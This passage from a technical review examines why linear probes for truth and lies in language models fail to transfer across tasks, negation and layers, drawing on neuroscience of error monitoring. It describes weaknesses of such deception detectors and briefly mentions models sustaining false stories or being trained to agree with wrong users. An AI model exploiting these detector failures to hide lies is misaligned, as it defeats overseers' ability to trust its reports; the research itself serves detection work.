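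In the toy model, the probe w = g has an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold halfway between the classes, its accuracy is 84%. If the task mean then shifts by g and the threshold stays the same, the probe's AUROC is still 0.92, but it flags 99.9% of the lies and 84% of the honest answers, so its accuracy falls to 58%. The shape decoder failed on the parallelogram in the previous section for the same reason.

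One way to correct the threshold without labels is to move it to the average score on the new task. This works if half of the new cases are lies. If only 10% are, the average is close to the scores of the honest answers. In the toy model, the detector would then catch 96% of the lies but also flag 42% of the honest answers. Setting a threshold for a new task therefore requires either some labels or a good estimate of how common lies are.

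### Targets that are comparisons

Some targets make a further demand on the model, because they depend on whether two other variables match. Consider these four sentences:

- Paris is in France. (true)
- Rome is in France. (false)
- Paris is not in France. (false)
- Rome is not in France. (true)

Let f be +1 if the city really is in France and −1 if it isn't. Let p be +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The sentence is true when f and p have the same sign, that is, when f × p = +1. Truth is therefore an exclusive-or of fact and polarity, like the grouping of the red circle with the blue triangle in the previous section.

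Suppose that the model represents fact and polarity in a purely factorized way, so that apart from noise the activation is

m + f·a + p·b

with fixed vectors m, a and b. The two true sentences are at m + a + b and m − a − b, and the two false ones are at m + a − b and m − a + b. As with the colored shapes, both pairs have the same midpoint, so δ is zero. Each class's scores scatter symmetrically around the same value, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

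A linear probe can read truth only if the model has already combined fact and polarity and stored the result along a further direction c:

m + f·a + p·b + f·p·c

The difference between true and false is now 2c + 2a among affirmative sentences and 2c − 2a among negated ones, because true negated sentences have f = −1. This matches the toy model, with a shared part g = 2c and a specific part s = 2a that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of "this sentence is true" and "this fact holds". If a is longer than c, the probe ranks negated sentences backwards. With the lengths used above, its AUROC on them is 0.03.

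This would explain why most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored below chance on negated sentences. The derivation shows only that such a geometry would produce inversion, so a low score alone cannot confirm that the geometry is there. Direct evidence comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), whom Ying and colleagues credit with finding a two-dimensional truth subspace that accounts for the failures on negation.

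The correctness of a yes-or-no answer is also an exclusive-or of answer and fact, since "yes" is correct if the fact holds and "no" is correct if it doesn't. An error detector trained only on questions that the model answered with "yes" could succeed by reading only whether the fact holds, but it would then give reversed results for "no" answers. A lie is also a mismatch, between what the model asserts and what it believes.

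The argument also holds when there are more than two values. Suppose ten true statements each place a different city in its own country, and ten false statements are made by shuffling the countries. If the activation were the sum of a vector for the city and a vector for the country, the true and false groups would have the same mean, because each city and each country occurs once in both. So even the truth of a plain affirmative statement depends on how its parts relate, and a linear probe can find it only where the model has processed both parts and compared them.

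A nonlinear probe can compare fact and polarity itself, for example by multiplying their scores. Its success would show that the model represents both, but not that the model has computed whether the sentence is true. This matters for a lie detector because the probe may be using the model's knowledge to compute a truth value that the model never computed.

The model may also represent the comparison only weakly, like the exclusive-or in the distorted square with its corner at 0.5. A probe trained on only one value of p or only one answer will then mostly detect one of the inputs to the comparison.

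### What the covariance-weighted cosine measures

Researchers often judge whether two tasks share a truth direction by the ordinary cosine between their probe directions. Ying and colleagues propose a weighted version, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

w_Aᵀ T w_B / √( w_Aᵀ T w_A × w_Bᵀ T w_B )

Here w_A is a probe trained on the old task and w_B is a probe trained on the new one. T is the covariance of all activations in the new task, with both classes together.

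For any two directions, the covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new task's data, because w_Aᵀ T w_B is the covariance of those scores and the terms under the root are their variances.

The correlation between two probes' scores can be very different from the probes' ordinary cosine. Suppose the data vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem to be opposites. But the second dimension hardly changes the scores, which have a correlation of +0.98. Language models are a milder case. Ying and colleagues estimate that the models' activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The ordinary cosine between the truth probes in their study was near zero for most pairs of tasks, including pairs with nearly perfect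 transfer. They suggest that this is also why Azizian and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer.

The weighted cosine is also closely related to the separation. Suppose that w_B is the best possible linear probe for the new task, w_B = Σ⁻¹δ, and use the within-class covariance Σ in place of T. Then:

- the numerator is w_Aᵀ Σ Σ⁻¹ δ = w_A·δ
- the second term under the root is δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, which is the square of the best probe's separation, d_max
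- dividing by √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) turns the numerator into the separation d of the old probe

The result is d/d_max, the old probe's separation on the new task as a fraction of the best possible one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derive this ratio, and also the version for the full covariance T. When the two classes are equally common, T equals Σ + ¼δδᵀ, because the distance between the classes adds to the overall variance, and the weighted cosine becomes

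(d / d_max) × √( (1 + d_max²/4) / (1 + d²/4) )

In the toy model, the probe from task 1 has a separation of 0.89 on task 2, where the best possible is 4.47. The ratio, 0.2, equals the ordinary cosine because the noise is equal in all dimensions. With the full covariance, the weighted cosine is 0.45.

If d_max is large, the formula approaches d/√(4 + d²). Both this expression and the AUROC are S-shaped functions of d, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. Plotted against each other, they form almost a straight line, with

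AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted cosine

near the middle. This explains the R² of 0.98 that Ying and colleagues had reported for truth and lie datasets without a theory. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte then found an R² of at least 0.93 in eight settings, which covered three models, several layers, and also gender classification and general language tasks. For the ordinary cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06.

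The linear fit depends on how one computes the cosine. With the within-class covariance, R² on the truth data fell from 0.98 to 0.83, because the AUROC does not vary linearly with the ratio d/d_max. With a difference-of-means probe as the reference w_B, R² fell to 0.79, because that probe may be far from the best one. In simulations, the relation also weakened when one class was rare, as lies would be in ordinary use.

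The limit d/√(4 + d²) is exactly the correlation between the old probe's scores and the new task's labels, which makes the result less surprising. If the new probe separates its classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so the old probe's correlation with those scores is nearly its correlation with the labels. This seems to have happened in the experiments. The estimated d_max for the truth datasets in Llama-3.3-70B ranged from 88 to 478 standard deviations, although 4.4 is enough for an AUROC of 0.999. Values this high probably reflect overfitting, since each activation had 8,192 dimensions and no dataset had more than about 4,000 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will typically separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

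Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte computed the cosine on one half of each target dataset and the AUROC on the other half. The high R² can be interpreted as mostly showing that how well a probe agrees with the labels in one half of a dataset predicts how well it agrees with them in the other. This is a valid check on the measure, but it doesn't predict how well a probe will transfer to a task without labels.

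The weighted cosine can't forecast a probe's score on an unseen task, because w_B has to come from labeled examples of that task. Unlabeled examples are enough to estimate T, but they don't show in which direction the classes differ. Anyone who has the labels can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine can still help explain transfer after the fact, for example by showing that two probes with a near-zero ordinary cosine rank the same cases alike. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that w_B could instead come from an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The accuracy of the forecast would then be limited by the quality of that direction.

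### Theories that train a new readout for each task

Neuroscientists have derived similar formulas for a different problem, in which the neural code stays fixed but each new task gets its own readout. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) studied how well a readout can tell two new concepts apart after a few examples of each. They took an image network trained on 1,000 categories and showed it pictures from 1,000 others. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the network's activity over m examples of each and used the difference between the two averages as the readout's weights, which makes it a difference-of-means probe. Its accuracy was 98.6% with five examples per category and 92.0% with one. In an untrained network, or on raw pixels, accuracy was around 50 to 65%.

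Their theory treats the activity for each concept as an ellipsoid and predicts an error of 1 − Φ(SNR) on test examples of concept a. The main terms of SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, are

½ × ( ‖Δ‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ) / √( 1/(D_a m) + ‖Δ·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δ·U_a‖² )

The vector Δ connects the centers of the two concepts, in units of the size R_a of concept a. Four properties of the code determine the result:

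- The signal, ‖Δ‖², is the distance between the centers.
- The bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1, is negative if a varies more than b. With few examples, the boundary then cuts into a.
- The dimension, D_a, is the effective number of directions in which examples of a vary.
- The overlap terms, ‖Δ·U_a‖² and ‖Δ·U_b‖², measure how much the examples vary along the line between the centers.

As m grows, every term except the signal and the overlap for a goes to zero, which leaves ½‖Δ‖²/‖Δ·U_a‖. If both concepts have the same covariance, this is half the separation d of a difference-of-means probe on its own task, so the few-shot formula and the AUROC formula agree.

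The bias term can push accuracy on one class below chance without any inversion. After learning from one example of each of two flowers, the readout recognized 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, because the boundary was badly placed, as with the fixed threshold above.

The dimension term rewards variation that is spread over more directions. For a given total amount of variation, each direction then gets less of it, and an example's random deviation is less likely to point the same way as those of the training examples. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast this with the number of familiar objects that a linear readout can separate at once, which is higher when each object's activity has few dimensions.

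The theory also predicted classification errors on recordings from macaque visual cortex, where average accuracy after five examples was 84%. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) applied the theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* and found that the distance between concept centers accounts for the differences in accuracy between visual areas. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses the same formula to study how networks generalize to unseen relational rules.

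Success in this kind of test does not imply that an existing probe will transfer. In the toy model, a new probe trained on plenty of labeled data from task 2 has an AUROC of 0.999 on that task, while the task 1 probe has 0.74. The code is equally good in both cases, and the only difference is whether the probe was trained on the new task. Even a few labels from the new task help a lot. If the noise fills 100 dimensions, five lies and five honest answers from the new task are enough for an AUROC of about 0.96. Unlimited data from four other tasks gives 0.84.

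The theory of Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* covers many tasks that depend on the same underlying, or latent, variables. Each task divides the space of these variables with a flat boundary, for example small shapes from large ones. A difference-of-means readout learns each task from p examples, and its average error over all tasks is

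(1/π) × arctan √( π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/n − 1 )

The four properties of the code from the previous section appear here as c (how closely the activity tracks the latent variables), D (how many dimensions it spans), f (how separate the variables' directions are, and how similar in strength) and n (how little noise lies along those directions). More examples reduce the error due to c and D, but not the error due to f and n. With no noise along the coding directions, the error falls to zero as the number of examples p grows if f is 1, but never falls below 25% if f is 0.5.

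The formula favors factorized codes, and the researchers prove that the best code represents independent variables along orthogonal directions. But a factorized code of fact and polarity would not necessarily be good for detecting false sentences. Every task in the model is a flat division of the latent space, whereas truth depends on the exclusive-or of fact and polarity, which no flat division can capture. Truth would have to be a separate latent variable with its own direction, which is the same requirement as the vector c·f·p above.

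Neither theory covers a readout that stays fixed while the task changes. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung leave to future work the case where test and training data have different statistics. The AUROC formula still applies to a detector with fixed weights, but its δ and Σ come from a task for which nobody has labels yet.

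## When brains and networks form codes that carry over

A detector for a model's own errors can transfer only if the model represents errors similarly across tasks. The closest biological case is people noticing their own mistakes, often before anyone points them out, whether they have pressed a wrong key or taken a wrong turn. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, by Fu, Sajad and colleagues, reviews recordings from the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In both humans and macaques, some neurons there change their firing rate most strongly about 100 milliseconds after a wrong action. This change comes before any feedback, so it can't be a response to feedback. Some of these neurons fire more after errors and others fire less, and a linear decoder can use both by giving them weights of opposite sign.

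### One population of neurons, two tasks

Fu, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, asked whether such signals are the same in different tasks. They recorded single neurons in 34 patients who had electrodes in their brains for diagnostic tests before epilepsy surgery. In the Stroop task, a patient saw the word "red", "green" or "blue" in colored letters and pressed the button for the color of the letters, ignoring the word. In the multi-source interference task, the patient saw three digits and pressed the button for the one that differed from the other two. For "311" the answer is 3, but the 3 is in first position and the other two digits are ones, so both its position and its neighbors suggest 1. Mistakes in the Stroop task therefore come from the habit of reading, while mistakes in the multi-source task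 come from misleading positions and neighbors.

In Caltech's *To Err Is Human*, an article about the study, Fu reports that the pattern of activity after an error in one task looks very similar to the pattern in the other. But only some neurons responded to errors or conflict in both tasks. Others responded in only one, and the two kinds were intermixed. The same population therefore supported two readouts, one for errors of any kind and one that kept the details of the task.

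An invented example with three neurons shows how this can work. The first neuron adds one unit of activity after an error in either task, the second only in the Stroop task, and the third only in the digit task. An error moves the activity by (1, 1, 0) in the Stroop task and by (1, 0, 1) in the digit task. The readout (1, 0, 0) detects errors equally well in both, and (0, 1, −1) distinguishes Stroop errors from digit errors. As in the earlier toy model, a difference-of-means probe trained on the Stroop task alone would mix the general signal with the task-specific one. Its weights would be (1, 1, 0), and with equal noise in each neuron, it would separate errors from correct responses half as well on the digit task as on the Stroop task.

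The study also examined conflict, which occurs when a stimulus suggests a wrong response, whether or not the person gives it. According to *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of research on how people direct their behavior, conflict from position and conflict from neighboring digits each had its own subspace. When a stimulus contained both, the two patterns combined linearly, as in a factorized code.

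### Conflict signals that stay within a task

Xiao, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-task specificity and within-task invariance of cognitive control processes*, found almost no such sharing. Electrodes implanted in 16 epilepsy patients measured the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. In one session, each patient named the font color of color words (Stroop), pressed a key for the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five (Flanker), and said the position of the number that differed from the other two in a set of three (Number). Conflict slowed responses in all three tasks. Of 694 recording sites, 134 showed a clear effect of conflict on fast, high-gamma activity in at least one task. The effect appeared in only one task at 118 of these sites and in two tasks at the other 16. No site showed it in all three.

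The researchers then trained linear classifiers to tell trials with conflict from trials without it. A classifier trained on Stroop trials with the words "green" and "blue", for example, could detect conflict in trials with the word "red", and the other two tasks gave similar results. But when the test trials came from another task, average accuracy fell from 82.6% to 55.3%. A code can therefore generalize to new stimuli within a task and still transfer poorly to other tasks.

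Part of the drop occurs because the researchers built these classifiers from sites that responded to conflict in exactly one task, which are the sites least likely to support transfer. But classifiers that used every conflict-sensitive site, or all the sites in prefrontal cortex, also transferred very little. Even with much looser criteria for an effect, only two of 748 sites responded to conflict in all three tasks.

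The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Xiao and colleagues analyzed only correct trials, because their patients made too few mistakes, so their result doesn't cover errors. They also ended each analysis at the response, and the error signals arise after it. Timing matters for conflict too, since Fu, Sajad and colleagues report that different neurons signal it before and after a response, and that activity patterns do not generalize between the two periods. For a language model, the corresponding choice is which token to read. Probes on the last token of a question and the last token of the answer could find codes that differ in how far they carry over.

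Fu, Beam and colleagues used button presses in both of their tasks, so Xiao and colleagues point out that a signal common to the two could reflect this shared way of responding. Most of the tasks that Xiao and colleagues gave their own patients required speech, and many of the sites that responded to conflict in two tasks did so in the two spoken ones. The same concern applies to any pair of truth-probe datasets that share an answer format.

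In *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing*, Sabo, Varlet and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a much larger sample. They analyzed EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 507 people who did Stroop, Simon and change detection tasks. In the Simon task, a letter told people which hand to use, and conflict arose when the letter appeared on the opposite side. In the change detection task, people reported which of two bars had changed in brightness while the other might change in orientation. Linear classifiers detected conflict within every task but transferred only between some pairs of tasks, and the researchers conclude that the mechanisms for processing conflict partly overlap. The Stroop recordings came from a different day and a different EEG system with half as many electrodes. This could by itself make transfer to or from the Stroop task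 harder, but it could not explain the transfer that did occur.

Badre's review suggests why a brain would keep both general and specific error signals. A general signal that something has gone wrong is enough to raise attention or slow the next response, but to correct the mistake, the brain also needs to know what kind it was. Badre interprets the signals in the single-neuron data as intermediate in generality, tied to a source of conflict that recurs across tasks. If language models are similar, a detector trained on arithmetic errors might work on other calculation errors but fail on misremembered dates.

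### Why learning many tasks produces an abstract code

Johnston and Fusi trained artificial networks to find out what makes a code abstract. Their simulated stimuli vary along five continuous latent variables. A first network scrambles these variables into a code with close to 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units are active for any one stimulus. A linear classifier trained on this code for half of the stimulus range does well on that half but much worse on the other. A second network receives only this code and is trained to make several yes-or-no classifications of each stimulus at once. Each classification divides the space of latent variables with a flat boundary at a random angle, so it depends on several variables together.

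With a single question, the last layer before the output collapses onto one dimension that encodes little besides the answer. With two questions, a flat, two-dimensional code for combinations of the latent variables comes to dominate the layer. Once there are at least as many questions as latent variables, the layer represents all five variables abstractly. This result also held when the network learned by trial and error from rewards, and when most of the questions had little to do with the latent variables.

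A simplified case shows why several questions are enough even if none of them asks about a single variable. Suppose that stimuli vary in size and brightness, both centered on zero. One question is whether size + brightness is positive, and the other is whether size − brightness is positive. If the last layer contains a graded score for each question, half the sum of the scores is

½ [(size + brightness) + (size − brightness)] = size

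and half their difference is brightness. A linear decoder can therefore read size in the same way whether the stimulus is bright or dark. With only the first question, the layer would hold just the sum, and size could not be separated from brightness. In practice the network learns yes-or-no answers and need not keep exact scores, so this is a reason to expect an abstract code and not a proof that one must form.

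This account fits the digit network of Bernardi and colleagues, which coded abstractly only the two variables it had learned to report. It also fits the recordings of Wójcik and colleagues, who followed two monkeys from their first encounter with the rule that the XOR of a color and a shape predicts a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, but with experience they increasingly broke off trials that would bring no reward.

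Early in learning, decoders could read color, shape and XOR from 376 prefrontal neurons recorded over the sessions. Each neuron responded to a seemingly random mixture of the three. Over training, decoding accuracy fell for color, for shape, and for the shape's width, which had no bearing on the reward. Shattering dimensionality also fell, but accuracy for XOR did not change detectably. The neurons shifted from responding to random mixtures towards being selective mostly for XOR. In the researchers' simulations, an XOR decoder trained on one color is at chance on the other when neurons respond to random mixtures, but transfers perfectly when they are selective only for XOR. The shared axis that later formed for new stimuli continued this shift.

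The truth of a sentence that may be negated is also an XOR, of whether the underlying fact holds and the sentence's polarity (affirmed or negated). XOR could be decoded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex from the start, but the neural activity came closer to a dedicated XOR code only as the monkeys learned that XOR predicted the reward. Similarly, truth could be decodable from a language model's mixture of fact and polarity long before the model has a separate direction for truth, and a probe's accuracy on its training distribution might look the same in both cases.

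Learning one task thoroughly can also reduce transfer. In simulations Badre describes, networks that share components between tasks learn new tasks faster, but the tasks interfere when the network has to do them together. Networks with a separate pathway for each task avoid this interference but learn new tasks more slowly. Badre suggests that long practice may shift people towards separate codes for each task. The amount of training on a variable is therefore a poor guide to whether its code is abstract. It matters more whether different tasks have to use the same variable.

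### Hidden context in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang looked for the same geometry in language models. They turned the monkeys' reversal task into text. On each trial, the model received a made-up word such as "baf" or "teq", chose left or right, and then received an outcome of $25, $5 or $0. Each session used four words, and every 15 to 32 trials the correct response switched for all four without warning. As with the monkeys, the model shows inference if, after a single failure under the new rules, it responds correctly to a word that has not yet appeared under them.

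The researchers ran 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, through 30 sessions each. They discarded sessions in which the model still had not learned the responses just before a switch. They classed a session as "inference present" if, across all the session's switches combined, the model did better than chance on the first new word after the failure. Only 16.2% of sessions qualified, and the share rose steeply with model size. Humans qualified much more often, but the study excluded people whose overall accuracy was below 80%, which favors humans in this comparison.

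Sessions with inference had a more abstract code for context. The clearest test trained a decoder for context on two of the words and applied it to the other two:

| Code for context, just before the response | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CCGP across words | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| PS across words | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The models had a nearly perfect abstract code for the words printed in the text, whether or not they succeeded at inference. Its CCGP across contexts was 0.99 in both groups, and its PS was above 0.95. The code for the variable they had to infer was weaker and less consistent. Truth is closer to the inferred variable, since a model has to work it out from the words and what it knows.

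The code for the words was already well established in the lower third of the layers, while the code for context grew stronger with depth. In the upper third, CCGP for context across words was 0.81 in sessions without inference and 0.92 in sessions with it. This difference was weaker or inconsistent in the lower and middle layers. Model size had a less clear effect on geometry than on behavior. Ordinary decoding accuracy for context rose significantly with the number of parameters, but CCGP and PS only tended upwards. For the response, larger models had higher decoding accuracy but their coding directions were less parallel, so a larger model does not necessarily have a more abstract code.

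These comparisons do not separate how abstract a code is from how much information it carries. Ordinary decoding accuracy rose along with CCGP, and in the upper layers it rose by slightly more when the researchers used all eight combinations of context, response and outcome. More of the successful sessions also came from larger models, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to model size. In sessions where the model failed to infer, the CCGP for context was already about 0.90 before the new word appeared, so an abstract code was not sufficient for inference. A model can apparently hold a variable in a transferable form without using it in its next answer.

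Two experiments that changed the models give stronger evidence. In the first, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on other sequences from the reversal task, using ordinary next-word prediction and no geometric objective. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, PS for context from 0.481 to 0.638, and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666. Training a model to predict text that depends on a hidden variable can therefore make its code for that variable more abstract. But ordinary decoding accuracy rose more than CCGP, from 0.750 to 0.869, so the gap between accuracy on familiar and left-out conditions grew from 0.16 to 0.20. Judging the fine-tuned models by ordinary accuracy would overstate how much transfer improved.

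In the second experiment, the researchers directly trained the models to make the coding directions of context, response and outcome more parallel, which amounts to raising PS with known pairs. This training included no next-word prediction on the task, yet it raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%, 2.7 times the original figure. Accuracy on the first new word rose by 0.21 when the researchers applied the training to the upper layers, by 0.17 in the middle layers and by 0.05 in the lower layers, though this last gain was not significant.

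This result suggests that parallel coding directions help cause inference. But the training objective requires the context of every trial, so the model may also learn from it which trials belong together. To separate the two effects, one could train a model to make context readable without making its coding directions parallel, and check whether inference improves as much.

These measurements all concern context in a task with four words and two rules. They show that language models can form abstract codes for a hidden variable, and that training can strengthen those codes. Whether models form such a code for truth depends on what they learn from ordinary text.

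### What this predicts for truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a truth code can arise. They trained a one-layer transformer, the standard design for language models, on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later text.

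Suppose that half of all texts give only correct capitals, and the other half pick each capital at random from a list of 100. A model that has learned the capitals but doesn't use the truth of earlier statements should give the correct capital a probability of about 50%. If it does use the truth of the first statement, it can raise the probability for the second to about 99% when the first was true, and should lower it to 1% when the first was false. The gain is the same when the first statement is about France and the second about Peru, so the model benefits from a signal that means "true" for both.

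Together with the results on many tasks, this leads to the prediction that a model should represent truth more abstractly when more of its outputs depend on it, provided they do so in a similar way across topics. For example, a writer may call a false statement about any subject a misconception, and predicting this favors a shared code. To predict how the writer will correct the statement, the model also needs to represent what was wrong with it. Ordinary text involves both kinds of prediction, so a model should have both shared and task-specific components, as the human error signals do.

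The prediction is less favorable for a model's own errors. During its initial training, a model predicts text that people wrote, and that text doesn't depend on whether the model would have answered correctly. A code for "this statement is false" could still respond to the model's wrong answers, but only where the model represents the correct answer well enough to detect the conflict. For lies, the prediction should depend largely on what follows the lie. A model that keeps up a false story over a long conversation needs to track both the story and the truth for many later answers, whereas a single false reply requires little such tracking. Later training may change these dependencies, for instance by rewarding agreement with users who are wrong.

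The parallelism score offers a direct test. One would take the mean activation of true statements minus that of false statements in each topic or form, and compute the cosines between these differences. In the earlier model of negation, the shared part g stays the same and the specific part s reverses, so the cosine is

(|g|² − |s|²) / (|g|² + |s|²)

If s is twice as long as g, as in the inverted case there, the score is −0.6. If they are equally long, the score is 0, and a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences is at chance on negated ones. If g is twice as long as s, the score is 0.6, and the probe keeps three fifths of its original separation on negated sentences, assuming equal noise in every direction. On the account above, the score should rise during training as more of the model's predictions depend on truth, and it should be highest for the topics and forms that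 ordinary text mixes most often.

Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosine similarities between truth probes, but this result is inconclusive because the probes' weights depend on the noise as well as on the difference between the classes.

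## Statement truth and the choice of layer, prompt and difficulty

Simple true and false sentences are the easiest material for testing a detector. Researchers can check every label and write the same fact in several forms to see which changes make a probe fail. The best-studied change is adding the word "not".

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer LLaMA model, using affirmative sentences about six topics. The probes were 81–83% accurate on a seventh topic, scientific facts, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by adding the affirmative version of every test sentence and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

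The toy model predicts the first result if the specific part s of the true-false difference reverses under negation and is longer than the shared part g. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences should then cancel s, but here it helped little. One likely reason is that only 3% of the training set was negated, alongside about 16,000 affirmative sentences. A difference-of-means probe trained on that mixture would keep 93% of s. But the probes used here were small neural networks, which could in principle have treated negated sentences separately.

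Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method mentioned earlier. The probes gave almost perfectly opposite scores to each statement and its negation, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. They were mostly detecting the word "not", which also produces opposite scores because it appears in only one sentence of each pair.

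Their deeper objection applies even to an accurate probe. People can label only sentences whose truth is settled, so in any training set truth largely coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Logical consistency can't separate these properties from truth, because the probability that a sentence has such a property and the probability that it doesn't also add up to 1. True sentences that few people believe would separate truth from common belief, but they are scarce in both training and test data.

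A signal that predicts truth is not necessarily the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe or act on them. They therefore adopt three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding: a pattern of activations must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

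### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suspected that probes fail on negation because they detect how closely words are associated, and "Beijing" and "China" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement about a city's location has a correlation of 0.85 with its truth, but the correlation is −0.63 for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country.

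They therefore trained probes on city statements together with their negations. Average accuracy on other datasets rose, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. That improvement could come from including the word "not" in training. But adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also improved transfer, although the other datasets look little like number comparisons. This fits the idea that training on opposites cancels a dataset-specific part that reverses between them.

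Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a probe direction to the activations of false statements while LLaMA-2-13B judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones. The difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77, and including negations raised this to 0.85. The logistic regression directions scored only 0.13 and 0.33.

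However, adding opposites did not always help. For number comparisons, it lowered the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it improved classification. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text, with no reference to truth, scored 0.70. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in these test sentences, so the experiment shows that the model uses the directions, but not that they represent truth.

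### How the balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues described the geometry behind this remedy as a plane spanned by two directions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computes them from the true-false differences of means, t_A for affirmative sentences and t_N for negated ones:

- the general direction t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N
- the polarity direction t_P is proportional to t_A − t_N

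t_G is the direction of the shared part g, and t_P is the direction of the part s that reverses. In the earlier model of fact and polarity, t_G lies along c and t_P along a. The name "polarity direction" for t_P is a little misleading, because in that model t_P represents whether the underlying fact holds, and a separate direction, b, represents whether the sentence contains "not".

Vicidomini's measurement on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B is in effect the parallelism test proposed in the previous section. At layer 14, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If t_A and t_N are equally long, s is about 1.6 times as long as g. A probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. If noise were equal in every direction, this cosine would give the probe an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated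 sentences. The decomposition thus predicts the inversion but underestimates its size, presumably because the noise varies by direction.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that such results depend on the layer. They trained a logistic probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. Each probe read the last token of a true or false statement from one of nine tasks:

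| Task | What the truth of the statement depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | one negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | a count over two cities | exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | a count over five cities | exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany |
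| F5 | two counts over six cities | exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on F0 was almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. But on F1, the negated version, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it ranked F1 correctly only from the middle layers onwards. Testing on held-out F0 sentences would not have separated these layers, so choosing a layer that way could have produced a detector that was inverted on F1.

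Over the same range of layers, t_G replaces t_P as the direction that explains more of the variance related to truth. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of this variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analyzed in the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If the shares are proportional to squared lengths, s is about twice as long as g at layer 7, the case in which the toy model gave an AUROC of 0.03. At layer 12, s and g are equally long, and the toy model predicts chance performance.

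Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. The shared and specific parts therefore have to be measured separately at each layer. Together, they leave about half of the truth-related variance unexplained at layer 7 and a third at layer 12.

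### More than two directions

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions by changing the model's answers instead of classifying its activations. They asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, then searched for sets of up to five orthogonal vectors. Adding a vector should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one, and unrelated outputs should stay about the same. A cone is the set of all combinations of these vectors with nonnegative weights.

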